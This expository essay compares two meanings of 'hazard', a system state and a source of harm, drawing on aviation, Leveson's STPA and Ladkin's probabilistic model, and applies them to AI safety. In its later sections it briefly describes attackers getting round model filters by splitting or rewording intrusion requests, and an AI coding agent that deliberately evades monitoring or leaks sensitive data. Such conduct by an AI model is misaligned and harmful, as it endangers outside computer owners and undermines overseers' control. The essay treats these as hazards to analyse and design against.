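# Two meanings of "hazard" in AI safety: a system state and a source of harm

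## Losses, hazards and risk in the study of accidents

In the study of accidents, a hazard is something people try to deal with before it does harm. Engineers, regulators and disaster researchers all use the word as a technical term, but with different meanings. Some use it for a source of harm, such as a toxic chemical or a mountain, while others use it for a bad state of a system that people design or run, such as an aircraft flying too close to the mountain.

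The FAA's *Risk Management Handbook* (2022), the US aviation regulator's guide for pilots, uses the airport at Elkins, West Virginia, as a teaching case. The airport sits in a valley at 1,987 feet, with ground and obstacles to its east and west rising as high as 3,631 feet, and the handbook states that the mountains "are a hazard". The risk to most aircraft flying by sight is low on a clear day with light winds and higher at night, but the mountains are a hazard in both cases. The pilot can go around or above them, leave at another time, or cancel the flight.

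In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, observes that people in aviation often use "hazard" for something in the aircraft's surroundings, such as a mountain in its path. In her own field, system safety, the hazard lies within the system that engineers are designing, or in the relation between that system and an object outside it. The hazard is then the aircraft flying too close to the mountain. Her list of hazards for ground-based air traffic control includes an aircraft under control getting too close to a fixed obstacle other than its touchdown point on the assigned runway.

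Both descriptions fit the same flight, and the same crash if there is one. The pilot uses "hazard" in the source sense, to mean anything with the potential to cause harm. The engineer uses it in the state sense, to mean a system state or set of conditions that, combined with worst-case surroundings, will lead to a loss.

AI safety draws on two communities that came to words such as "hazard" by different routes. System safety began in the 1950s, when American aerospace engineers such as C. O. Miller and Jerome Lederer needed to manage the complexity of military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Leveson came to it from computer science, after an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about "software safety" on a torpedo project. Machine-learning safety research is younger, and its boundaries are not settled. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a field whose members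 test models for dangerous capabilities, try to read models' internal computations, look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, and write governance proposals. Many of them care most about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Some authors treat the whole field as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this view because it would leave out theoretical and policy work that also aims to prevent harm.

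AI safety texts use "hazard" in both senses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adopts the state sense almost word for word from Leveson's school, while other authors call a model's capability or a malicious user a hazard. The difference matters because people who work on safety list hazards and then base further work on those lists. If authors used the word only in passing, it probably wouldn't matter much.

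### What a hazard list is for

A hazard list is meant to be written before any accident. Premium on Safety (2023), a magazine for pilots, gives the example of a hangar where someone slips on a freshly cleaned floor, and the staff then record the wet floor as a hazard and put out cones. A better-run hangar would have recorded the hazard before anyone slipped.

Engineers can draw up the list before the system exists. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method that Leveson's school uses, recommend starting while the system is still a concept, when a change costs little. There may be no parts to inspect at that point, but the engineers can already write down what must not happen.

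Leveson uses the example of an automatic door. For the door alone, one reasonable hazard is that it closes on someone. If the door is in a building, another hazard is that people cannot get out during a fire. If it is in a train, a third is that it opens while the train is moving between stations. Engineers could not find the second or third hazard by studying only the door, because both come from the larger system it belongs to. Leveson identifies six hazards for train doors. Each yields a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet, which engineers usually obtain by negating the hazard.

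| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| The train starts with a door open | The train cannot move while any door is open |
| A door opens while the train is moving | Doors stay closed while the train is moving |
| A door opens out of line with the platform | A door can open only once the train has stopped in line with the platform, except in an emergency |
| A door closes while someone is in the doorway | The doorway is clear before a door begins to close |
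| A door that closes on an obstruction does not reopen, or does not close again afterwards | The door reopens so that people can clear the obstruction, then closes by itself |
| Nobody can open the doors to escape between stations | Some means exists to open the doors anywhere once the train has stopped |

The third and sixth rows conflict. A door that opens only at platforms traps people in a burning train, and the exception for emergencies is meant to resolve this. Leveson argues that engineers can still choose among several designs if they find such a conflict on paper, but may have to keep the design they have if they find it late.

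Testing and monitoring also start from the list of hazards. In STPA, analysts use the hazards to work out how control of the system could go wrong. Leveson and Thomas use the resulting scenarios to write test plans and to choose leading indicators, which are measurements that warn of rising risk before a loss occurs. Under FAA (2023), an order on managing safety risk, staff monitor whether the controls on known risks still work, and they begin a new round of analysis if they find an ineffective control or a potential hazard that nobody had recorded.

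Pilots also list hazards, but in a different format. On one form in the FAA's handbook, the pilot enters hazards under four headings (pilot, aircraft, environment and external pressures), then the likelihood and severity of what each might cause, then a way to reduce the risk. Terrain has its own row. The pilot uses the form to decide whether to make a single flight, while Leveson's list is for the people who will design and operate a system for years.

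If a hazard is missing from either kind of list, nobody designs against it or tests for it, except by luck. No tool produces such a list. Leveson writes that making one takes domain knowledge and subjective judgement, and that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only the set that stakeholders agree to avoid. Sometimes an authority decides for them. The US Department of Defense requires makers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident. Even a very complex system seldom has more than a dozen high-level hazards, in Leveson's experience, and engineers who start with a longer list tend to produce a disorganised and incomplete one.

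### Loss, system, boundary, environment, failure and risk

A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable. On a family's car journey, an injured passenger is a loss, and if the family is going to a wedding, missing the ceremony may be one too. Leveson and Thomas use the term this broadly, including pollution, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. For a spacecraft that was to study an icy moon, the engineers' list of losses included a later mission finding microbes from Earth there and mistaking them for native life.

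A *system* is a set of parts that act together towards a common goal, such as a car with its brakes, software and driver. The analyst decides where to draw the *system boundary*, and Leveson advises drawing it around whatever the designer or operator can control. A carmaker would put the brakes inside the boundary and the road surface outside it, while a highway authority would put the road surface inside.

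The *environment* is whatever lies outside the system's boundary and can still affect the outcome, such as ice on the road or a child running after a ball. In Leveson's example of a chemical plant, a toxic release harms people only if they are nearby, and the wind may carry it towards or away from them. The plant's designers can work to prevent the release, but they cannot control the wind, and houses may later be built near a plant that once stood far from any town. If the analyst widens the boundary to include the local government, zoning rules and evacuation plans fall inside it, and more people become responsible for preventing the loss.

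A *failure* occurs when a part or a whole system does not do what its specification requires, as when a headlamp burns out. Leveson and Thomas collect cases in which preventing failures would not have prevented the accident. On the coast of Washington State, rental cars once would not start after a ferry crossing because the rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The devices worked exactly as their makers intended, but the ferry system came to a halt until enough tow trucks arrived. In another case, the landing legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew that such legs did this, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Failures that pose no danger, such as a dead bulb in a glove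 compartment, are just as common.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In an FAA example, traffic on a busy street is always a hazard, in the sense of a source of harm, but it creates little risk for a person on the pavement. The risk becomes significant when that person starts to cross.

### A company that rents out a model

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose AI model, one that customers can put to many uses the developer has not specified, and rents out access to it over the internet. Customers use it to draft letters and write programs. The model can also find software flaws that let an intruder make a program do what its owner never intended. The loss the company wants to prevent is a break-in to the computers of outsiders, who may never have heard of the company.

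All of this is plausible. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for building websites, that more than 40,000 sites use. Otto reported it, but others have malicious aims. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has observed both organised hacking groups and ordinary criminals adopting AI, including frameworks in which several AI agents work through the stages of an intrusion.

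The ability to find software flaws helps both intruders and the people who repair software. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so that they can secure important programs. These organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A flaw can also be found without leading to a break-in. Attackers had exploited two of the 300 flaws from Anthropic's efforts that a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck examined. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic concedes that it is hard to build safeguards that are both strong and precise when the same ability serves attack and defence.

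In the example, the boundary includes the model, the customers' accounts, the filters that block certain requests and answers, and the company's staff. Real companies have more elaborate versions of each. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals three tiers of access with progressively weaker filters. Applicants prove their identity and describe their work, and the company retains their data to watch for misuse and can withdraw access at any time. The Hacker News reports a test of one Claude model on 50 cybersecurity tasks. For a user outside the programme, the filters blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks in the lowest tier and none in the middle tier, where the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards.

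The company in the example has one model, one kind of account, one set of filters, and a few employees who can review and close accounts. Customers, attackers and other people's software are outside the boundary, because the company cannot choose what a customer wants or repair a stranger's web server. An attacker may well be a customer, in which case the account is inside the boundary but its holder is outside.

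## Hazard as a state of the system

Leveson's definition needs a boundary like the one around the company that rents out its model, because it assigns one part of an accident to the system and the rest to the surroundings. For Leveson, a hazard is a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to an accident when it coincides with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". An accident is an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. Leveson and Thomas keep this definition but write "loss" where the book has "accident", because some industries speak of accidents and others of mishaps or adverse events. The book also gives the definition as a formula:

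Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

The plus sign stands for "together with". The arrow means that a loss follows when both are present.

### The definition clause by clause

The state of a system is what is true of it at a given moment, such as which of a train's doors are open and how fast the train is moving. The definition uses the words "set of conditions" because a hazard often requires more than one. An open door is normal when a train is stopped at a platform, and movement is normal when the doors are closed, but the combination of movement and an open door is a hazard.

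The word "state" is a little awkward when the hazard is a relation to something outside the system, such as an aircraft's closeness to a mountain. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin points out that an object does not usually count as changed when only its relations to other things have changed.

Because Leveson's definition refers to "worst-case" conditions, a system can be in a hazardous state even if good luck prevents an accident. *Hazardous States and Accidents*, an Entropic Thoughts blog essay that restates her ideas, gives the example of a commercial jet that landed safely with less than 30 minutes of fuel. The jet was in a hazardous state because it would have crashed if conditions had been worse, for example if the airport had closed its runway. Many people did not see the problem, since the jet had a fuel reserve, needed it and used it.

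The same system state can lead to an accident on one occasion and not on another. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 passengers and crew. A few years earlier, one of its sister ships had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge the same way without incident. The accident report suggested that in deeper water, and at less than 18 knots, people on the *Herald*'s car deck would probably have had time to notice the doors and close them. Water depth is part of the environment, but the ship's speed and the design of its car deck, which had no dividers to stop water from running to one side, are part of the system. An analyst could therefore include the speed and the deck design, along with the open doors, in the conditions that made up the hazard.

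Analysts can call a state a hazard without estimating how probable the worst case is. Leveson considers likelihood later, when she rates a hazard by the worst damage it could do and how likely the state is to occur. She calls this rating the *hazard level*. Her measure of risk combines the hazard level with how long the hazard lasts and how likely it is, once present, to lead to an accident.

The strong wording "will lead to" means that the analyst can describe surroundings so bad that nothing is left to prevent the loss. Entropic Thoughts goes further and replaces Leveson's one-way implication with a two-way one, so that an accident happens if and only if the system is in a hazardous state and the environment is unfavourable. That holds if "hazardous state" covers every dangerous state, but not if it covers only the hazards on an actual list, because an accident can start from a state that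 nobody wrote down.

The practical advice is the same with either arrow. The author's child liked to play around cliffs and promised not to fall. The child could not guarantee that, because falling depends partly on things outside a child's control. So the author asked the child to promise instead to stay at least a child's height back from any ledge unless someone was below, ready to catch.

Some later texts use "can" instead of "will". The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions that, in specific surroundings, "can lead to an incident or loss". Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes a hazardous state as one where a loss can occur under some conditions. However, her 2011 book had given "can lead to an accident" as an example of how not to define a hazard.

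### Why "potential to do harm" is too wide

Leveson objected in 2011 to defining a hazard as any state that can lead to an accident or has the potential to do harm, because almost every state of a system fits that definition. An aircraft in the air might crash, so it would be in a hazardous state for the whole flight. The designers of an air traffic control system can do little about that, because they cannot keep every aircraft on the ground. Leveson concludes that the definition should leave out any state that the system must normally be in to do its job. The remaining states are closer to the accident, and designers have more freedom to make them impossible. In air traffic control, the hazard is then two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation, rather than any two aircraft in the air.

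Leveson makes this argument on practical grounds. It shows that a hazard list that includes every flight is of no use to a designer, not that people are wrong to call flying dangerous. It works best against definitions that apply "potential to do harm" to the states of a system. In the source sense, the potential belongs to a thing, such as a chemical, which engineers can sometimes remove. A factory may be able to switch to a less toxic solvent, for example, and still make the same product.

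Whether a state counts as a hazard depends heavily on whether the system "must normally be in" it. Every flight has to end close to the ground, so Leveson's air traffic hazard about fixed obstacles has an exception for the touchdown point. Sometimes no exception can separate a system's purpose from its danger, as in her example of a nuclear bomb. The surest protection against accidental detonation is not to build the bomb, and the most effective safeguards short of that also make it less likely to detonate when its owners want it to.

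The formula alone does not rule out counting an aircraft in flight as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas concede that flight could arguably lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. Ruling it out takes an extra requirement, which they state in their handbook.

### Testing four candidates

The handbook has three criteria for a system-level hazard:

- It is a state or condition of the system, so neither a cause inside one component nor a state of the environment will do.
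- It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
- It is a state to prevent.

| Candidate | A state of the system? | Loss in some worst case? | A state to prevent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in flight | Yes | Arguably | No, because aircraft exist to fly | Not a hazard |
| Brake failure | No, it concerns one component | Yes | Yes | A possible cause of a hazard |
| Release of toxic chemicals | Yes | Yes, if the wind carries them to people | Yes | A hazard |
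| Unsafe flight | Unclear, because the condition has no description | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition | Too vague to use |

Leveson and Thomas leave brake failure off the list of hazards because naming a component this early narrows the search, and the team may then overlook less obvious causes. They start from the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Preventing it requires control of deceleration, acceleration and steering, from which they derive ten sub-hazards. One is too little deceleration on landing, and brake failure is among its possible causes. Another, which could occur even with brakes in perfect order, is deceleration after V1, the point in the take-off run beyond which it is too late to stop safely.

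The handbook also describes a landing in which an aircraft decelerated too little for reasons other than a broken brake. The runway was so wet that the wheels skimmed over the water. Software was meant to block the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, while the aircraft was in the air. It did not register the landing, so the pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

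"Unsafe flight" fails for a different reason. The list is meant to define what "unsafe" means for this system, so an entry that uses the word is circular. According to Leveson and Thomas, some analysts who wrote "aircraft experiences an unsafe state" struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases. Leveson and Thomas also advise against "unintended" and "accidental". Analysts can avoid the problem by naming the condition, for example that the aircraft is out of control or too close to another aircraft.

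Their format for writing a hazard has three parts, in any order: the system, the unsafe condition, and a link to the losses it can cause. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" links to loss of life, damage to the aircraft, loss of the mission and loss of customer satisfaction. A satellite's inability to collect scientific data also counts as a hazard, although it endangers nobody and links only to loss of the mission. If stakeholders have ranked the losses, analysts can use the links to rank the hazards too.

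Leveson and Thomas suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a team with more than about seven to ten system-level hazards should group or combine some of them. The team can then add detail through sub-hazards, like the ten for aircraft on the ground, although many analyses don't need them.

### Failures, events and conditions

The definition does not mention failure. C. O. Miller, one of the founders of system safety, warned that understanding the difference between safety and reliability requires distinguishing hazards from failures. Engineers build fail-safe systems so that a failure leaves the system in a safe state. Better reliability can even make an accident worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

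Hazards can also arise when nothing has failed. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. As Leveson describes it, operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. The liquid reacted with the catalyst pellets and formed gas. An automatic protection system then shut to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, and this trapped the gas in the reactor. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. Every safety feature worked as designed until the vessels burst.

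Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the composition of the catalyst had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. An engineer looking for parts that might break would have missed the problem. "Runaway reaction" is one of Leveson's standard examples of a hazard in a chemical plant, and it covers the explosion whatever its cause. But even with that hazard on their list, the engineers would still have had to question their belief about the catalyst to foresee the explosion.

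Safety specialists have also argued over whether hazards are events or conditions. Leveson thinks it doesn't matter, as long as the analyst is consistent. The release of chemicals is an event, and the resulting presence of chemicals in the atmosphere is a condition. Events produce conditions, which lead to further events. The only difference she sees is that an event is limited in time, whereas a condition lasts until another event changes it. One choice may still be better for some purposes. For example, her measure of risk includes how long a hazard lasts, which is easier to ask about a condition. If the analyst treats hazards as events, a hazard is the same as an *incident*, her word for an event that could have caused a loss but did not.

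### How the boundary fixes the hazard

Leveson calls defining a system's hazards "an arbitrary but important step", because analysts can draw the system's boundary wherever they like. She advises drawing it around what the designer can control. Designers list hazards in order to eliminate them, and they can eliminate only the hazards that their designs can affect.

In her chemical plant example, Leveson draws the system boundary around the plant and defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals. Death or injury among people who live nearby is the loss, not the hazard, because it depends partly on things the plant's designers do not control. The designers still have a duty to people outside the boundary, since they must give the authorities the information needed for emergency plans. A government agency may share responsibility for the hazard, although its part may be limited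 to approving the design and inspecting the plant.

If the boundary also included the local government, the analyst could add a hazard such as people who live within reach of a release and have no way to evacuate. That hazard would make no sense on the list for the plant alone.

Leveson describes a hazard during a spacecraft launch that engineers might control through the spacecraft's design, the launch site, the launch procedures, the launch control system or some combination of these. If they draw the system boundary around the spacecraft alone, they may have to give up more of what they want from it than if they also used the other parts to control the hazard.

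Adding a safety device also changes a system's hazards. Most commercial aircraft carry TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Its designers had to consider that TCAS might itself bring aircraft too close together, send one into the ground, or interfere with instructions from air traffic control. In July 2002, TCAS and a ground controller gave conflicting instructions to pilots over Überlingen, Germany, and two aircraft collided. A hazard list for TCAS alone, or for ground control alone, could easily have missed the conflict between them.

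Moving a part into a different system can turn a good constraint into a dangerous one. In Leveson's example of an automatic door in a building, a reasonable constraint is that the door opens whenever someone asks. On a train, the same constraint would let passengers open the door at full speed. Leveson therefore works from the larger system down to the component. For the train, the hazards are that a closing door hits someone, that someone falls out, and that people cannot escape from danger inside. From these she derives the six door hazards she gives the designers.

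### From hazard to constraint

A hazard written in the handbook's format is easy to turn into a safety constraint. The analyst keeps the system, inverts the condition, and replaces the link to losses with a link to the hazard. For example, "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects".

Leveson and Thomas add another kind of constraint for when prevention fails. If aircraft violate minimum separation, the violation must be detected and measures taken to prevent a collision. The constraint deliberately doesn't specify how, because requiring a collision avoidance system would commit the team to a solution before it had looked at the alternatives. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes both kinds of constraint for AI.

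Engineers then divide the constraint among the parts of the system. In Leveson's example, air traffic control must give advice that keeps aircraft safely apart and provide alerts when they are in conflict. TCAS must give pilots effective warnings in time and must not cause a near-collision that would not have happened without it. Inverting the hazard does not determine how large the minimum separation should be. Air traffic control must also move as many aircraft as it can, and letting them fly closer together is one way to move more.

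On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Jennifer Homendy (2026), chairwoman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the board's investigators found no evidence of mechanical failure in either aircraft. She also reports that between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times.

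Close encounters between aircraft were a warning for years before the midair collision over the Potomac River, when there were no collisions to count. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration had data showing repeated close encounters, but did not analyse the danger sufficiently or act in time.

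The aircraft could come this close without anyone breaking a rule. In an earlier urgent report, the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet, the maximum altitude allowed on its route, could have only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airplane landing on the runway that the airliner was approaching. The routes were never meant to keep helicopters clear of airplanes, though some Army pilots assumed that the published altitudes did.

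The measures for detecting a violation did not prevent the collision either. An alert sounded in the control tower, as it often did, and about 20 seconds before the collision the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner. They said they could. At about the same time, TCAS warned the airliner's pilots of traffic but gave no instructions for avoiding it, because its designers had suppressed such instructions below 900 feet to limit nuisance alarms. Homendy reports that TCAS operated as designed.

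"Minimum separation standards" do not set a fixed distance for pilots who are keeping clear of other aircraft by eye, and controllers at the airport routinely allowed helicopter pilots to do this around airplanes. Many of the 348 closest encounters may therefore not have violated any standard. An analyst who wants the hazard to include those encounters has to specify a distance in its definition.

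## Problems with defining a hazard as a state

If a definition of a hazard leaves out dangerous encounters near an airport, an analyst can fix it by choosing a larger distance. But in *Hazards, Risk, and Incoherence* (1998), Ladkin argued that better definitions cannot close every such gap. He described a small system whose probabilities can be calculated by hand, and showed that it can suffer a loss without ever having been in a hazardous state.

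Ladkin criticized the definition in Leveson's 1995 textbook *Safeware*, which counted a system state as a hazard if, in certain surroundings, it would "lead inevitably to an accident". He described this definition as the result of about seven years' research into how engineers use the word "hazard". By 2011 Leveson had dropped "inevitably" and written the worst case into the definition, so it matters whether Ladkin's argument depends on "inevitably".

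### Ladkin's model

The model contains three objects, x, y and z. Each object has one of three properties, which Ladkin numbers 1, 2 and 3, and it can change only from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. He writes the overall state as three digits, so 123 means that x is at 1, y is at 2 and z is at 3. Objects x and y form the system, and z is the environment. One object changes at a time, and all possible changes are equally likely. In state 112, any of the three objects can change, each with probability 1/3. In 113, z can no longer change, so x and y each have probability 1/2.

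The system starts with x and y both at 1, while z is equally likely to start at 1, 2 or 3. The goal is to have x at 1 and y at 3. The loss is state 123, and it counts even if the system later reaches the goal.

Ladkin finds the hazard by asking which states of x and y would lead to the loss if z behaved as badly as possible. With x at 1 and y at 2, z can complete the loss alone by reaching 3 before x or y moves again, so that combination, which covers 121 and 122, is a hazard state. When x and y are both at 1, no behaviour of the environment, z, makes the loss inevitable. Even if z is already at 3, the loss needs y to move, and x may move instead, which puts 123 permanently out of reach. The start state is therefore not a hazard.

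The probabilities follow from how often a run reaches the states just before the loss. A run passes through 112 with probability 4/9, because a third of runs start there, and in another ninth the run starts in 111 and z moves first. It passes through 113 with probability 13/27, because a third of runs start there and a third of those that reach 112 go on to 113. It passes through 122 with probability 5/27, of which 4/27 comes from 112 and 1/27 from 121.

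| Event | Working | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The system enters the hazard state | 111 to 121 (1/3 × 1/3) plus 112 to 122 (4/9 × 1/3) | 7/27, about 26% |
| A loss comes through the hazard state | 122 to 123 (5/27 × 1/3) | 5/81, about 6% |
| A loss comes without the hazard state | 113 to 123 (13/27 × 1/2) | 13/54, about 24% |
| Any loss | 5/81 + 13/54 | 49/162, about 30% |

### Can hazard and risk be joined?

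Leveson's textbook defined risk as the hazard level combined with the hazard's duration and its "danger", the likelihood that it leads to an accident. Ladkin sets duration aside. The only loss in the model has a severity of 1, so the hazard level is just the likelihood of the hazard, 7/27. Ladkin asks what value of "danger" could turn this into 5/81, the risk of a loss through the hazard.

Danger has to be negative if the analyst adds it to get risk, and greater than 1 if the analyst divides. Multiplication requires a danger of 5/21, which Ladkin rejects because the probability of any state, path or move in the model has a denominator with no prime factors except 2 and 3, while 21 is divisible by 7. The remaining option, subtraction, gives a danger of 16/81 (his paper mistakenly has 16/27). But subtracting danger to get risk is absurd, so he concludes that no plausible arithmetic connects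 the two.

This objection fails if danger is a conditional probability, which is the natural way to read "the likelihood of the hazard leading to an accident". Out of every 81 runs, on average 21 enter the hazard state and 5 of those end in the loss. The probability of the hazard is therefore 21/81 = 7/27, the danger is 5/21, and their product is 5/81, as Leveson's recipe requires. The denominator 21 has a factor of 7 because a conditional probability divides one of the model's probabilities by another, and Ladkin's rule about denominators does not cover such ratios.

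The figure of 5/21 is of limited use, though, because it averages two different cases. If z is at 1 when the system enters the hazard state, the loss follows one time in nine, because z still has two moves to make. If z is at 2, the loss follows one time in three. The average is weighted by how often each case occurs, which depends on where z began.

| Where z starts | Chance of entering the hazard state | Loss through it | Loss without it | Danger |
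|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/9 | 2/27 | 1/18 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Undefined, since the system never enters it |
| 1, 2 or 3, equally likely | 7/27 | 5/81 | 13/54 | 5/21 |

The same system with the same hazard is twice as dangerous in one setting as in another. An engineer who measured the danger at one site and used that number at another could be wrong by a factor of two, even in this simple example. Ladkin also recognized this problem, noting that a correct calculation treats each joint state of system and environment separately, with its own probability of ending in the loss.

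### Losses that bypass the hazard

The other objection, that a system can reach the loss without entering the hazard state, is harder to answer. The total probability of loss is 49/162, and runs that never enter the hazard state account for 39/162, or about four-fifths of it. Even if engineers made the system leave the hazard state safely every time, 39 runs in 162 would still end in the loss. Ladkin concluded that any definition of risk through hazards alone is "seriously misleading".

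The later wording drops "inevitably" but keeps "will lead to a loss". From the start state, the loss happens only half the time, even with z at 3. To count the start state as a hazard, the analyst has to weaken "will" to "can", or to something like "raises the likelihood of an accident to an unacceptable level".

Ladkin tried the version with a threshold. Aviation regulators have used thresholds as low as one in a billion for events with the worst effects. With a threshold near that, the start state is a hazard, and so is every other state from which the loss is still possible. Only states in which the danger has passed, such as any with x at 2, are excluded. Ladkin thought the purpose of the concept was to pick out the states that deserve extra attention, and a threshold this low doesn't do that. If the threshold is high enough to exclude the start state, losses can again occur without the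 system passing through the hazard state.

The criteria in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* raise a further problem, because they exclude any state the system must normally be in to achieve its goals. The start state is one of these, and so is Ladkin's original hazard state, because y cannot get from 1 to 3 without passing through 2. On a strict reading of the handbook, his system therefore has no hazards, even though a loss occurs in 30% of runs.

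A better fix is to define a hazard as a relation between the system and something outside it, as Leveson does with the aircraft and the mountain. In correspondence with Ladkin about the paper, Ken Garlington pointed out that the US military's standard on system safety defines a hazard as a prerequisite of a mishap. By that definition, the hazards are the joint states 113 and 122. The calculation then covers every loss, since 13/27 × 1/2 + 5/27 × 1/3 = 49/162. Ladkin replied that if hazards are just the last states before each accident, one might as well list the accidents, and that an analyst who adds earlier states will count some losses twice.

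That reply is fair to anyone who uses hazards to calculate risk, but the joint states are useful for design. Suppose the engineers can sense z and hold y at 1 whenever z is at 3. Losses then fall from 49 runs in 162 to 10, and the change prevents no successes, because a run in state 113 could reach the goal only by passing through the loss. Leveson's train-door constraints also forbid a combination of conditions rather than either one alone.

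Ladkin later adopted a looser definition. His *Definitions and Terminology* defines a hazard as a phenomenon of a system, its environment or both that "substantially raises risk", although an accident remains less than certain. It defines risk, without mentioning hazards, as the expected severity of harm, an idea he traces to the mathematician De Moivre in 1711. This avoids both of his earlier objections, but it drops the boundary between system and environment that made Leveson's definition useful to designers. He does keep separate names, "system hazard" and "environmental hazard", for phenomena on either side of that boundary.

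He also considers a variant close to the state sense, in which a system hazard is enough to cause an accident when combined with some "reachable" state of the environment, one that could plausibly occur. He notes that routine airline flight would then be a hazard, because a storm strong enough to cause an accident is reachable. The variant needs an exception for states that follow from using the system as intended, but he leaves its form to further research.

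### When the environment contains an attacker

In Ladkin's model, the environment z changes at random, but when a company rents out a general-purpose AI model, the environment includes a person who wants the loss to happen.

Suppose the worst-case surroundings include a skilled attacker who has an ordinary account, splits an intrusion into requests that each look like routine programming, and has chosen a target with an unrepaired flaw. Almost any state in which the company has customers will then lead to a break-in, even one in which the filters are working, staff are at their desks and no account shows anything odd. The list of hazards would include nearly every state except those such as the service being switched off, so it wouldn't help staff decide what to fix.

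Storms raise this difficulty less, because people can grade them. Ladkin describes how the flying community sorts thunderstorms into numbered levels. Pilots watch a Level 3 storm closely and avoid one at Level 4 or 5. A storm's level can change quickly, though. At Dallas-Fort Worth in the 1980s, a storm went from Level 2 to Level 4 while a weather observer was in the bathroom, and an airliner that flew through it crashed. Unlike a storm, an attacker adapts to safeguards, for example by rewording a request when a filter blocks it, so the worst case shifts with every safeguard the company adds.

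Estimates of likelihood don't easily solve this problem. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin objects to international standards that define security risk as a combination of probability and severity, because "the notion of probability is misplaced" there. A vulnerability is a mechanism that lets software enter a bad state from which harm follows, and whether the software enters that state may depend on somebody's decision. In his earlier model, for example, an opponent who could choose the starting value of z would choose 3. The system would then lose half its runs without ever entering the hazard state, and the average over all three starting points would be irrelevant.

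One reply applies the handbook's exclusion. The service exists to be open to customers, so being open is no more a hazard than an aircraft being in flight. The analyst instead looks for narrower states that the company never wants, such as the service supplying working attack code to someone whose identity nobody has checked, or an account still getting help after staff have evidence of a break-in. Staff can prevent or detect both. However, an attacker who steals a checked account, or asks only for harmless-looking fragments, can cause the loss without either state occurring. This is Ladkin's bypass again, and it is worse here because the attacker deliberately looks for it.

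Another reply is that the definition refers to "a particular set" of worst-case conditions, not the worst conditions imaginable. The company can grade attackers roughly as pilots grade storms, and record which grade each hazard assumes. A state with all filters on might be safe against a curious amateur and hazardous against a criminal group with many stolen identities. This makes the list of hazards usable again, but the list then depends on a judgement about attackers that can go out of date. The person who found and reported the WordPress flaw was an amateur, so the amateur grade now has to cover more capable attackers than it once did.

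The opponent may even be inside the system boundary. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats an AI coding agent as part of the developer's organisation. One of its three methods looks for accidents that grow out of ordinary variation in people's work. The paper acknowledges that this method assumes everyone, including the software, is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evaded monitoring would break that assumption. It is sensible to include such an agent in what the developer must control, but doing so does not make it cooperative.

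### Two analysts, two lists

Analysts choose the boundary, so they can identify different hazards for the same kind of system. For example, two published analyses of companies that build the most capable AI models identified very different hazards.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* draws the system boundary around the developer's organisation and lists six losses and eight hazards. Its worked example is the hazard that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* derives 18 hazards from a threat model, a prepared account of what could go wrong. Its worked example is an AI agent sending sensitive data to outsiders.

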